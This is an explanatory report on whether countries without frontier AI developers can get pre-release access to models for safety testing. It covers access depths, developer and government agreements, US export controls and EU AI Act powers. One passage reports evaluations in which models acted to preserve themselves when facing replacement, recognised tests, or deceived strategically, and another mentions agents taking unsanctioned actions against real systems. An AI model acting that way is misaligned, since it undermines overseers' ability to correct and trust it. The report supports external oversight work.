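# Whether middle powers can get pre-deployment access to frontier AI models for testing

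## What pre-deployment access is

Pre-deployment access is the ability of an outside evaluator to test an AI model before its developer releases it. The term is used in the debate about frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. A few companies build them, mostly in the United States and China. The American companies include Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; OpenAI, which makes the GPT models; and Google. Anyone else needs the company's cooperation, or a law that compels it, to examine a frontier model before release.

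Several governments have set up national evaluation institutes, public bodies that test advanced models and are usually called AI safety or security institutes. Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in 2025. The US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) the same year. In the European Union, the AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. UK AISI assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a study for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank.

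The institutes look mainly for abilities that could cause large-scale harm. They test whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software, and whether it gives real help to someone trying to make a biological or chemical weapon. They also test for loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down a model. This requires studying what the model tends to do as well as what it can do. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) notes that UK AISI recorded nineteen events across ten evaluation runs in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real systems and people.

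### Middle powers

The term "middle power" has no settled definition in AI. *A Roadmap For AI Middle Powers*, by the policy researcher Anton Leicht, uses it for most advanced economies outside the United States and China, and names Germany, France, India, Japan and South Korea. Schwab and colleagues don't require an advanced economy, because that would exclude countries such as Kenya and Nigeria, which are drafting demanding rules for AI developers. They define a middle power as a jurisdiction that has some weight in the market or in rule-making but hosts no frontier developer, meaning that no developer headquartered there had trained a general-purpose model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations by 30 July 2026. Leicht has since moved towards the same criterion. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Race Worth Winning* (2026), which he wrote with Dean Ball, describes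 middle powers as nations "without frontier AI development capability".

A middle power here is a jurisdiction with economic or political weight that hosts no independent frontier developer. The lack of a developer matters more for access than wealth does, because it leaves the government with no domestic developer to inspect or regulate.

The word "independent" is there because of Britain. Schwab and colleagues include Britain among their twenty jurisdictions, and treat France and Canada as the boundary cases because Mistral AI and Cohere train general-purpose models there that fall below the computing threshold. But Google DeepMind, which builds the Gemini models, has its headquarters in London, so Britain hosts frontier research under an American owner. The British government has also had more access than any other government outside the United States. If Britain cannot get something through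 goodwill, Japan and Canada are unlikely to get it that way.

### Four arrangements that go by the name of access

News reports tend to run together four quite different things.

One kind of access is for testing a model before release. In 2024, US AISI and UK AISI jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it that October. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* says the testing took place during "a limited period of pre-deployment access".

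Use under a restricted release differs from pre-deployment access because the developer has already decided to release the model, though only to chosen organisations, usually so that they can find and repair weaknesses in their own systems. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme, for example, vets cybersecurity researchers and then lets them use more permissive versions of its models for defensive work. Anthropic's restricted release of its Mythos model is another example. A government included in such a release gets a useful tool, and perhaps a good idea of what the model can do, but has no say in whether the model was fit to release.

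Testing after release needs no special permission beyond the terms of use. In early 2025, for example, researchers at Aim Security Labs found that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, which was already in use, leak private data. Open-weight models allow much deeper testing, because anyone can download their parameters and examine the internals on their own machines.

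Finally, a developer may brief government officials on its own test results without giving them access to the model. Developers that have signed the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a 2025 guide to complying with the AI Act, must submit a Safety and Security Model Report before release, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

Only testing before release gives an outsider the chance to find a danger the developer has missed, in time for the developer to act on it before it can harm the public.

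### How deep the access goes

Testing before release can range from a few days of asking the model questions to a close study of its workings. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) breaks access down into depth, information and time.

With black-box access, the evaluator gives the model questions or tasks and reads its answers, sometimes together with its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. This is enough to find obvious dangerous abilities and some jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. But testers can try only a tiny fraction of the possible prompts, and the results depend heavily on how skillfully they prompt the model. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the safety document for a model released in September 2025, considers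 a hypothetical model that inserts a security hole into its code about once in a million requests. A tester who gave it ten thousand coding tasks would have roughly a 1% chance of seeing this happen at least once.

Grey-box access gives the evaluator partial access to the model's inner workings. The evaluator may see log-probabilities, which show how likely the model is to produce each possible next word or word fragment. The evaluator can use these to calculate the chance of a given answer directly, without waiting for the model to produce it. The evaluator may also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples the evaluator chooses. Fine-tuning can reveal abilities that ordinary prompting does not, so it gives a better estimate of the most harm the model could do if misused.

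With white-box access, an evaluator can read and alter a model's activations, the numbers that pass through the network as it runs, and use gradients, which show how small changes inside the network would change the output. The evaluator can then look for internal signs of deception, or alter the activations to produce behaviour that no prompt had triggered. Researchers have used these methods on open-weight models and found harmful behaviour that black-box tests missed. Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that no external evaluator had yet tried them on closed models.

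The version of the model the evaluator gets matters just as much. Companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests and add classifiers, separate filters that block suspect prompts and answers. If the finished product refuses to explain how to grow a pathogen, the tester can't tell whether it knows how. The refusal would not stop a criminal with a good jailbreak or a thief with a copy of the weights. Evaluators therefore want a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse, and the option of turning the filters off. Comparing this version with the product lets them judge how dangerous the underlying model is and how much the safeguards hold back. Companies differ in the access they give. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), which compares eight companies, reports that OpenAI offered outside testers of GPT-5 both a helpful-only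 or base version and disabled filters, while Google offered testers of Gemini 2.5 Pro only disabled filters.

### Information, and the three access levels

Evaluators also work better when they know something about how the developer built and tested the model. Charnock and colleagues divide this information into training data, the settings in which the model will run, the developer's internal test results, and its safety measures. Even a small disclosure is often useful. For example, the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions to the model, can show whether a wrong answer came from a lack of knowledge or an instruction not to help. When the nonprofit evaluator METR tested GPT-5, OpenAI attested that METR's findings did not contradict its own results. This kind of attestation reveals no secrets, but METR could not check it.

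Charnock and colleagues combine all this into three access levels (AL), each of which includes everything in the level below it.

| | AL1 (black-box) | AL2 (grey-box) | AL3 (white-box) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Queries, versions from different stages of training, helpful-only version, chain of thought, filters on or off | Fine-tuning, control over how the model picks its words, log-probabilities, the filters' responses | Full activations and gradients, fine-tuning towards any objective, direct access to the filters |
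| Information | Dangerous topics included in or left out of the training data, system prompt, brief statements about internal tests, design and performance of safeguards | Tool settings, detailed methods of internal tests | Breakdown of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts, filter thresholds |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
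| Suited to | Minor updates, low-risk models | Large gains in capability | Step changes in capability, or releases that depend on the test results |

The levels are an attempt to define the "appropriate" access that the EU Code calls for but does not define. Charnock and colleagues interpret AL1 as the minimum access the Code requires its signatories to give an external evaluator, and consider AL2 feasible for frontier companies today. National institutes have already had parts of AL2. OpenAI and Anthropic have given UK AISI and CAISI several versions of their filters, along with the scores the filters produced and a list of known weaknesses.

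These labels are not yet used consistently, however. Charnock and colleagues place the raw chain of thought and the system prompt in AL1, while Hurel and colleagues use the same three labels but place both in AL2. A government negotiating for "AL1 access" would do well to list what that includes.

### A week or a month

The Code is more specific about time, giving "at least 20 business days", or four working weeks, as an example of a suitable period for most risks and methods (text reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu). UK AISI and the private evaluator Apollo Research had less than one working week for Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues.

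UK AISI received a snapshot of the model on 22 September 2025 and did what it called a "preliminary exploration". It put the model in invented situations where the model learned it was about to be replaced. The snapshot acted to preserve itself less often than earlier models did. Claude Sonnet 4 did so 1.9 times as often, and Claude Opus 4.1 3.3 times as often. But in 16.6% of cases the snapshot remarked, unprompted, that it seemed to be in a test, compared with 3.5% for Sonnet 4 and 1.6% for Opus 4.1. Apollo Research saw no strategic deception from the model in its tests, where comparison models had deceived in up to 12% of cases on some tasks. But it too could not rule out that the model behaved well partly because it recognised the tests.

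This is respectable work for a few days, and the comparison with older models is informative, but it does not show how the model behaves when it believes a situation is real. To find that out, the testers would have had to write more convincing scenarios, try them, fix the ones that failed and rerun the whole set. Charnock and colleagues think evaluators can seldom do this in three weeks or less. Testers who are short of time rely on existing material. UK AISI built on an evaluation tool and a scenario from Anthropic, although it designed and validated its own automated judge. Twenty business days would allow new tests and enough repetitions to separate a real difference from chance, though even a month might not be enough to determine whether a model is behaving well because it thinks it is being tested.

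The week of access to Sonnet 4.5 was relatively short. According to the Future of Life Institute, the longest continuous access an outside tester had was two to three weeks for GPT-5, three to five weeks for Gemini 2.5 Pro and more than five weeks at xAI, the company behind the Grok models. The xAI figure comes from the company's survey response, which did not name the evaluators. If it is right, Charnock and colleagues were wrong to think that no company had given access for more than 20 business days.

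### Why developers hold back

Developers have reasons for keeping access narrow and short. Outsiders may leak what they see or use it themselves, and a helpful-only model would be useful for a cyberattack. Log-probabilities can reveal a model's size and architecture. Evaluators who work for several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Supervising them takes staff time, and a month of outside testing can delay the release. A long test also has a drawback for the evaluator, because the developer may keep changing the model and release a different version from the one tested.

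It is hard to say how likely a leak is. The closest precedent that Hurel and colleagues cite is from February 2023, when Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved researchers and the full model, including its weights, soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. But Meta had given researchers the model itself. An evaluator who works through an interface never holds a copy of the weights, and even white-box tools can run on the developer's own servers.

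The RUSI study's access–risk matrix sets types of access against dangers such as model theft, tampering, accidental exposure and stolen passwords, and rates each combination low, medium or high. Querying a model rates high for jailbreaks but only medium for theft, which would require distillation, or training a copy on the model's answers. Permission to read the model's internals rates high for theft, and permission to alter them is the most dangerous overall. These ratings are the judgements of experts in workshops, and the study presents them as indicative. Google funded the project. The study leaves out government regulators as evaluators, and state-sponsored groups are among its main suspects for theft, so it gives a developer little direct help in deciding how far to trust a foreign government's institute.

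The safeguards it proposes come largely from ordinary cybersecurity: vetted staff, accounts that expire on a set date, secure computing environments from which nobody can export data, and contracts that oblige evaluators to destroy what they hold. Charnock and colleagues add non-disclosure agreements, work on the company's premises and, to save staff time, a single liaison officer. More advanced tools that would let an evaluator study a model without seeing its secrets are still too slow for computations on this scale. Monitoring can also hinder evaluators. Hurel and colleagues recommend that developers log and review test sessions, but the Code forbids its signatories to store or analyse an evaluator's queries without permission. An institute whose questions about pathogens are sensitive will be reluctant to give that permission.

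No technical fix removes the time limit set by a release date, but a developer can partly compensate with deeper access or more information. If it can spare only two weeks, it could offer log-probabilities, which give firmer results from fewer samples, or share its own test reports for the evaluator to build on. Charnock and colleagues warn against relying too heavily on this approach, because deeper access usually takes more time to use.

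## Which governments have access agreements, and what they promise

Access to unreleased models began with promises by companies and governments at two summits, followed by written agreements between developers and individual governments. The United States now has agreements with five developers for pre-release testing, whereas the middle powers' agreements mostly provide for sharing knowledge about testing.

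### The promises at Bletchley and Seoul

Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Ten countries, the European Union and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, joined its session on safety testing. The UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement of the session's outcome, says that models should be tested both before and after deployment.

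The statement gives the main role to governments with developers on their soil. They accepted growing responsibility for ensuring that outsiders evaluate models "developed within their countries", and would work with other governments "as appropriate". They also planned to share results with countries where a model would be in use, if they could do so safely. A country without a frontier developer could therefore hope for a report on a model, but it gained no way to get the model itself. The statement adds only that such a government remains responsible for protecting its citizens.

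Britain had secured a more concrete promise before the summit. Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic had agreed to give UK AISI access to their latest models before release, according to *Safety first?* (2024), a commentary by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. Six months later, the commentary cited recent press reports that three of the four developers had failed to provide the access UK AISI had asked for. When a developer did cooperate, UK AISI could usually only send the model prompts. UK AISI's first published test results, announced that May in its *Fourth progress report*, came from models that were already public. That fits the press reports but doesn't confirm them, since UK AISI may have kept any findings on unreleased models confidential.

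The second set of promises came on 21 May 2024, when sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul hosted by Britain and South Korea. AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, has the full text as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The companies promised to assess risks before deployment and to consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate". The possible evaluators include independent third parties, "their home governments, and other bodies their governments deem appropriate". The companies also said that if information was too sensitive to publish, they should share it with trusted actors, "including their respective home governments or appointed body, as appropriate".

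The commitments define a home government as "the government of the country in which the organisation is headquartered". For OpenAI and Anthropic, that is the United States. Korea co-hosted the summit, but it is the home government only of Naver and Samsung Electronics. Canada is the home government only of Cohere, and France only of Mistral AI. Britain's status is unclear because AGORA's copy of the commitments lists only Google, an American company, while the UK Government's press release from the same day, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, lists "Google / Google DeepMind".

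This wording doesn't entitle other governments to access, but it doesn't exclude them. The word "including" lets a company treat a foreign institute as a trusted actor, and a home government could name a foreign institute as a suitable evaluator, but neither is obliged to. Even a home government can insist on little, because companies promise only to consider an evaluation, not to supply the model for one. The final commitment is to explain "how, if at all" outsiders such as governments take part in assessing risks, so a company that involves no government can meet it by saying so.

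### The American agreements

The United States went further in August 2024, when US AISI signed separate memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. A memorandum of understanding records what two parties intend to do, usually without creating legally enforceable duties. NIST's announcement, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, says the institute would receive major new models "prior to and following their public release". It mentions no minimum testing period and does not define a major model. It adds that US AISI planned to work closely with UK AISI when suggesting safety improvements to the two companies.

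NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* records that the US and UK AI safety institutes tested o1 before OpenAI released it on 5 December 2024. They had already tested the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet together. Singapore's institute took part in neither test, both of which needed the developer's permission. It did join the other two that October and November in an exercise on Llama 3.1 405B, which needed no permission because Meta had already released it as an open-weight model. The three institutes used standard tests of school arithmetic, reading comprehension and performance in fourteen languages. NIST explained that they knew some of these were probably too easy to separate strong models, and mainly wanted practice in running an evaluation together.

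In May 2026 CAISI, the renamed American institute, added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to fit the Commerce Secretary's directives and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. A spokesperson told Axios that both companies remained partners under updated memoranda (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*).

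NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased. Developers frequently gave it versions with reduced or no safeguards. Specialists from other parts of government could take part. The agreements also allowed testing in classified environments, which matters for weapons-related questions because the test material itself may be secret.

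The 2024 announcement named UK AISI, but the 2026 one names no foreign partner, so Britain's access rests on its own dealings with the companies. OpenAI describes voluntary agreements with both the American and British institutes. *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI* (Lee, 2026) reports that Microsoft has similar agreements with both. When Anthropic listed its partners in October 2025, it described "formal agreements" with CAISI but "ongoing work" with UK AISI. The difference may have meant little at the time, because UK AISI had tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release only a month earlier. But according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 without first giving it to UK AISI, although OpenAI had just let the institute test GPT-6 Astra.

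### What the middle powers have signed

The table compares the terms of the middle powers' agreements, as the parties published or described them.

| Parties | Date | Access before release | Joint evaluation | Shared knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan's institute and Anthropic | October 2025 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Evaluation methods and best practice |
| Australia and Anthropic | April 2026 | Not mentioned | Only in Anthropic's description | Capabilities, opportunities and risks |
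| Japan's institute and OpenAI | May 2026 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Evaluation methods, industry-specific safety, cybersecurity |
| Singapore and Microsoft | June 2026 | A framework for access, to be explored | Joint research on methods and tools | Best practice and research findings |
| Korea's institute and OpenAI | June 2026 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Methods and benchmarks for high-risk fields |
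| Korea's science ministry and Anthropic | June 2026 | Not mentioned | Yes, including tests in Korean | Cyber threats and vulnerabilities |
| Canada and Britain | October 2026 | No developer is a party | Coordinated evaluations, to be explored | Capabilities, risks and evaluation methods |

**Japan.** The Japan AI Safety Institute's *米Anthropic社とMOCを締結しました。* (2025) summarizes the institute's memorandum with Anthropic. It describes an exchange of information and best practice on how companies can evaluate their models, but does not mention any particular model. The institute's memorandum with OpenAI seven months later is no stronger. In the Japan AI Safety Institute's *米OpenAI社とMOCを締結しました。* (2026), the two sides agree to "explore opportunities for cooperation" and to keep talking.

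A statement by Anthropic suggests that Japan may have had more than this, but it doesn't establish that the Japanese institute has tested a model before release. When Anthropic (2026) announced its agreement with Australia, it wrote that the arrangement mirrored those with institutes in the United States, Britain and Japan, where "early access and technical information sharing" had helped governments form an independent view. That sentence covers all three countries, and the American and British tests would be enough to justify it.

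**Australia.** In the same announcement, Anthropic promised more than its agreement with Australia provides for. It said it would share findings on new capabilities and risks, and take part in joint safety and security evaluations. The memorandum, which the Australian Government (2026) published in full, provides for "technical exchanges and collaborations" with bodies such as Australia's AI Safety Institute. This is one of nine points of planned cooperation, and others concern data centres, energy supply, start-ups and the use of AI in the public service. The memorandum is "not intended to have legal effect" and commits neither side to future arrangements. Anthropic could launch its next model without first showing it to the Australian government and would not breach the memorandum.

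**South Korea** has gone furthest towards joint testing. In May 2026 its science ministry asked OpenAI to work with the Korean AI Safety Institute on assessments and joint research, and OpenAI agreed to consider it, according to Asia Business Daily's *Korea Becomes Third Country Globally to Join OpenAI GTAC*. The resulting memorandum, signed in June, covers evaluation methods, benchmarks and technical information for tests suited to the Korean language and society. The parties left specific tasks and a schedule for later talks, DigitalToday reported.

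According to DigitalToday, the ministry's agreement with Anthropic that same month includes evaluations of models and autonomous agents. Anthropic (2026) describes this more narrowly, as "evaluating model safety in the Korean language". This work is useful because a safeguard that holds in English may fail in another language, and a Korean institute is well placed to do it. But it is unclear from either description whether the tests would come before or after release.

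Singapore's memorandum with Microsoft is the only one in the table that directly addresses access. The country's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and AI Safety Institute will work with Microsoft on "a framework" for how governments and infrastructure operators can get access to frontier models for purposes such as safety testing. The first product will be a white paper on what governments need and what developers can offer, TechNode Global reports.

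Microsoft is an odd partner for this. IMDA told Lee that the company is not a leading frontier developer as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are, but noted that it builds its own models and offers many others through its cloud service. Microsoft can give access to its own models, but an arrangement to sell OpenAI's or Anthropic's finished products doesn't entitle it to give a foreign government access to their unreleased ones. A good white paper could still give Singapore a draft to present to those companies.

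**Canada.** Canada's route to access is through the UK government. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) announces regular exchanges on frontier capabilities, risks and evaluation methods. The two governments can share sensitive reports through the channels of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance both countries belong to. They are still only "exploring" staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations.

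This could help Canada considerably. A Canadian specialist seconded to UK AISI might work on a model that no developer would send to Ottawa, and Canada could receive a British report on a dangerous capability before the product arrives. Both possibilities depend on Britain having access and on developers allowing it to share what it learns. Non-disclosure agreements, a common condition of access, could easily prevent that sharing. Canada and Australia also agreed in March 2026 that their institutes should cooperate, under the Australian Government's *Memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety collaboration between Australia and Canada* (2026). The two countries can pool their skills, but they have no access to share because neither hosts a frontier developer.

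### Whether any of this has led to a test before release

Korea's institute had evaluated 42 Korean and foreign models by August 2026, but none before release, the science ministry told Money Today (*Can't verify safety before launch?*, 2026). The newspaper contrasted this with Britain, where UK AISI had received an OpenAI model before launch and tested it on a simulated corporate network. In two of ten attempts, the model completed an attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

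American caution cannot be the whole explanation, because the Korean institute had not tested Korean models before release either. Korea is the home government of two companies that signed the Seoul commitments, so it had as good a claim under them as any government. But according to Money Today, it had no legal or institutional channel for receiving an unreleased model. Before negotiating with American developers, a government in this position has to decide who may receive a model, where they will test it and what they may do with the results.

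The ministry also said that Japan, Singapore, the EU, Canada, France and Australia had conducted no evaluations of commercial models with published results, and that Britain had conducted only its two joint projects with the United States. This count is too low, because UK AISI published an evaluation of Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April 2026 and Singapore took part in the published Llama exercise. It also leaves out any tests that governments kept secret, so it is weak evidence that the other middle powers have had no early access. However, none of them has publicly claimed a test like those that the British and American institutes describe.

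The timing of Anthropic's agreements suggests one reason they are so mild. The company signed with Japan in the week it opened its Tokyo office, with Australia as it prepared to open one in Sydney, and with Korea the day after its Seoul office opened. A safety memorandum is a friendly way to enter a market, and both sides can announce it during the chief executive's visit. But the company also wants something from the government at that point, so ministers could ask for the one-sentence wording the Americans obtained in 2024.

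### Mythos Preview, and access for defence

Four days after its institute signed with OpenAI, Japan obtained a frontier model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, by a different route. Anthropic had announced the model in April 2026 but did not release it to the public, because it was so good at finding software flaws and working out how to exploit them. About 50 organisations received it under Project Glasswing, a programme for repairing important software before attackers could use such a model against it. According to Information Age, the American and British governments were at first the only governments with access.

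On 2 June Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it had spent several weeks working with its existing partners, the security industry, maintainers of open-source software and the US government. Many of the new members supply software that organisations around the world depend on, and others work in power, water, healthcare and communications.

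Anthropic declined to name the newcomers, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). Information Age, citing the *Financial Times*, listed India, South Korea, France, Germany and Italy among the countries included, and Free Press Journal added Canada. Australia's signals intelligence agency confirmed that the Australian government was included. South Korea had been asking to join since at least May.

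Japan had also asked for access. Jiji Press' *Japanese Govt, Banks among 150 Entities Newly Given Mythos Access* (2026) reported that Satsuki Katayama, the finance minister, announced that the government and several Japanese financial institutions were among those newly given access to Anthropic's Mythos. She said the country was "very grateful" for help in preparing for threats to its financial industry. The digital minister, Hisashi Matsumoto, welcomed the wider access for "like-minded nations". Asia News Network's *Japan given access to Anthropic’s Mythos to boost cyber defence* (2026) reported that the National Cybersecurity Office would work with companies and IT firms to repair programs. Japan counts 15 industries as critical infrastructure, and the government would not say whether any company outside finance had received the model. Masaaki Taira, a former digital minister, met Anthropic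 executives and urged the government to consider how to extend access to the other critical industries.

The arrangement was entirely about Japanese software. A bank uses Mythos Preview to find and fix weaknesses in its own code, whereas an evaluator studies the model itself. By June, Anthropic had already decided how to release Mythos Preview, and partners had been using it for two months and had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Finance and cybersecurity officials spoke for Japan, and accounts of the arrangement include no role for the country's AI Safety Institute.

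Anything Japan discovered about Mythos Preview could in principle have influenced a wider release, because the public still did not have the model. The distinction therefore arguably matters less here than usual, but Japan had no agreed part in the release decision, and scanning code gives little opportunity to study biological risks or loss of control.

The practical benefit to Japan's banks was still greater than anything the institute's two memoranda had promised, because the banks could start repairing their systems at once. But foreign users could not be sure how long such access would last. Later in June, Washington temporarily cut them off from Anthropic's newer Mythos 5.

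## Who can withhold or compel access

To test an American model before release, an institute outside the United States needs the developer to agree to share it and the US government not to block access. A law in the institute's own country could in principle compel an unwilling developer to provide the model. Events in 2026 tested developers' willingness, US permission and domestic law in turn, and US permission turned out to matter most.

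### The developer's goodwill

In spring 2026 the European Commission could not yet compel developers to give it access to their models, so it had to ask. Lucilla Sioli, the director of the AI Office, told a European Parliament committee in May that talks with Anthropic had not led to access to its Mythos model, as LaCasse reports in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. Anthropic had also declined to discuss the model's cyber risks with members of the Parliament and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice.

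Soon afterwards OpenAI offered the Commission access to its own model for finding and exploiting software weaknesses. George Osborne, the former British chancellor who led the talks for the company, said it wanted to help Europe defend its institutions, utilities and infrastructure. Rivalry between developers can help a government that has no power over any of them. But the EU could learn little from OpenAI's model about Anthropic's, which had caused the alarm.

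Anthropic changed its mind in early June and offered the EU access to Mythos. The EU lost it within days, this time because of the US government, according to *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), a commentary from the London foreign-policy institute Chatham House.

### The June export controls

On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to two new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable 5 was the public version and would not answer certain questions about cybersecurity and biology. Mythos 5, which Anthropic meant for selected organisations, lacked some of these safeguards. Officials feared that users could get around the safeguards, according to *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026).

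The department used export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive goods and technology to foreigners, so Anthropic had to comply. The ban covered foreign employees of American companies and foreign partners who were using the models for cyber defence. Anthropic shut off both models for all users a day later. It objected that no developer could make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, and that applying the same standard across the industry would "essentially halt" new releases.

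The department then lifted its restrictions in two steps. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", all of them American, but kept Fable 5 blocked. On 30 June it lifted the remaining restrictions on both models, and Fable 5 was available again worldwide the next day. Foreign users did not regain access to Mythos 5 at the same time. Although the order had ended, Anthropic said only that it was working with the government to extend access to more organisations, including some abroad.

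OpenAI faced a milder version of this in the same weeks. At the administration's request, it first released GPT-5.6 only to partners that the US government had approved.

The June order shows how little protection an institute's agreement with a developer gives, although it concerned models that Anthropic had already begun to release and was aimed at foreign users in general, not at evaluators. Chatham House says such restrictions also cut off foreign safety institutes, and argues that excluding them weakens the evidence and trust governments would need in a shared crisis.

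Kim Myuhng-joo, the head of Korea's AI Safety Institute, said in July that the restrictions had unsettled his counterparts at other institutes, as Yoo reported in *US Mythos restrictions unsettle AI safety institutes, South Korean official says* (2026). At a meeting in Seoul, delegates called for earlier access to relevant information from the US government before it took similar action again. A warning would give an institute time to finish its tests but would not let it keep access to the model. Kim also worried that tighter American and Chinese controls could leave countries outside the leading group at a strategic disadvantage.

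### Britain loses its early access

On 1 September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without first giving UK AISI access. It was the first Anthropic model that the institute had not tested before release, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Comparable American organisations did get access. British officials saw signs of a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies, while the Cabinet Office said publicly that UK AISI was still working closely with Anthropic.

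Anthropic did not tell ITPro why it had left Britain out. In its launch announcement, Anthropic said that the model was available only to American organisations and that the company was "coordinating with the U.S. government" to widen access at home and abroad. This suggests that the government had some influence on the decision, but it does not show whether officials told Anthropic to exclude Britain.

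On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity, according to Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) describes Politico's sources as a senior administration official and a person familiar with the matter. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day.

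The stated aim was to ensure American systems were secure before partners received the models. This is a reasonable concern when a model can find flaws in widely used software, because a leak from a foreign tester could expose those flaws before American organisations had fixed them. The official also gave the blunter reason "Because they're American companies", and called the request standing policy for every new frontier model. But only weeks earlier, UK AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. Either the Americans had finished with that model first, or the policy was less consistent than the official suggested.

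Nothing in the reports indicates that the request was legally binding. Politico wrote that Anthropic appeared to have complied so far, and OpenAI declined to comment. The Commerce Department had shut down two models in June, so companies had good reason not to treat a White House request as optional.

The request put Britain second in line, which can leave it no time to test a model before release. An executive order of 2 June asks developers to voluntarily submit models for testing 30 days before general release, or about 21 working days. If American testers took the 20 business days that the EU's Code of Practice gives as a suitable period, Britain would have about one working day left unless the developer submitted the model earlier or delayed the release.

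On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that the administration had reversed the decision and that American developers could again give Britain early access. Reuters' account of the story, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (Straits Times, 2026), says that representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to requests for comment. The reversal is therefore less well established than the request, which a British official had confirmed.

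In Reuters' account, the request and the reversal concerned only UK AISI. The American reasoning would apply equally to an institute in Japan or Korea, but nobody has reported that either country received an assurance like the one Britain apparently did. A developer would probably check with the US government before giving either country's institute an unreleased model.

### What EU law can demand

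The European Union is the only middle power that can compel a developer to provide a model. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has had powers to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes these powers as a sequence of escalating steps.

| Article of the AI Act | What the AI Office can do | When it can do so |
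|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand technical documents, model reports and other information | When it needs to check whether a developer is meeting its duties |
| 92 | Evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts, with access through an interface or other technical means, including source code | When the information is insufficient, or when the Act's panel of scientific experts warns of a systemic risk |
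| 93 | Require a developer to comply or reduce a risk, and in the most serious cases to restrict, withdraw or recall the model | When it finds a breach of the rules or a serious systemic risk |

The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Google's parent company, Alphabet, 3% would be more than €9 billion. The law firm Wilson Sonsini points out on its blog, WSGR Data Advisor, that refusing access to a model can itself lead to a fine.

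The AI Office intends to start with what the European Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues" with developers, rather than with fines. The Commission says the office may use its formal powers where these talks are not enough. If a developer offers commitments during talks about a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

The AI Office's power to obtain a model before release is much less clear. Developers must notify the Commission once they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, so the office can learn of a model early and start asking about it. But WSGR Data Advisor describes the developers' main duties as applying to models "placed on the market", and Article 2 of the Act exempts research, testing and development before that point. A developer could therefore argue that the office must wait until release. The Commission could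 reply that developers have to assess risks during development, and that it must be able to check whether they do.

A restricted release may let the AI Office demand access to a model before the general public can use it, because the model is arguably on the EU market once its developer supplies even a few European customers. The Commission seems to have interpreted its powers broadly. In May, when Mythos was available only to selected organisations, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission would ensure that it received access "if needed" once its powers took effect.

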